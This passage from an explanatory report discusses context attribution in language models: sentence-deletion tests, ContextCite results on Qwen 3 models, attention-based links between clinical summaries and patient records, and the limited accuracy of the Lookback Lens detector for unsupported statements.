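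The objection is weaker when researchers delete whole sentences, because an article without its sentence about the flares still reads like an ordinary article, unlike one missing every second word. It is also weaker when the user only wants to know whether the model would have written the same statement without sentence A, since removing A tests that directly. The objection is more serious if the user wants to know how the model used sentence A in the original article, because the model may use the remaining sentences differently once A is gone.

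Another problem is that removing a sentence may hardly change the output if the model already learned the same fact in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, deleting the top source chosen by ContextCite had about 3.5 times as much effect on Qwen 3 8B as on Qwen 3 32B in one question-answering dataset, perhaps because the larger model relied less on the text. A small effect therefore does not always mean that the method chose the wrong passage.

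### Showing attention to people who read summaries

*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses attention to link each sentence of a clinical summary to sentences in the patient's records. It also uses the same attention signals to detect unsupported statements, and tests whether withholding poorly grounded text makes the rest more reliable. An interface could show doctors these links as an explanation of where each statement came from.

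To evaluate the links, the researchers asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which source sentences supported each part of the summary. This tests whether attention finds good citations, but not whether those sentences caused the model to write the statement. For example, a summary might say that a patient takes warfarin when the records say that the patient stopped taking it. The sentence about stopping probably caused the error, and a doctor would want to see it, but a method that looks for support should leave it out. An interface should therefore make clear whether a highlighted sentence is evidence for the statement or text that the model drew on.

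If the interface is presented as showing which source text the model used, its developers should run deletion tests on the model they use, with real summaries. Llama and Phi differ, so good results for one model do not justify using the same display for another. Weighting the attention heads with learned coefficients is a better starting point than averaging them, and highlighting whole sentences makes the links easier to test.

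Warnings about unsupported statements need even more caution. Lookback Lens scored 66.1 when it was trained on question answering and tested on windows of text in summaries. At that score, it would rate an unsupported passage as more trustworthy than a supported one in about a third of comparisons, so a doctor should still check the records when no warning appears.
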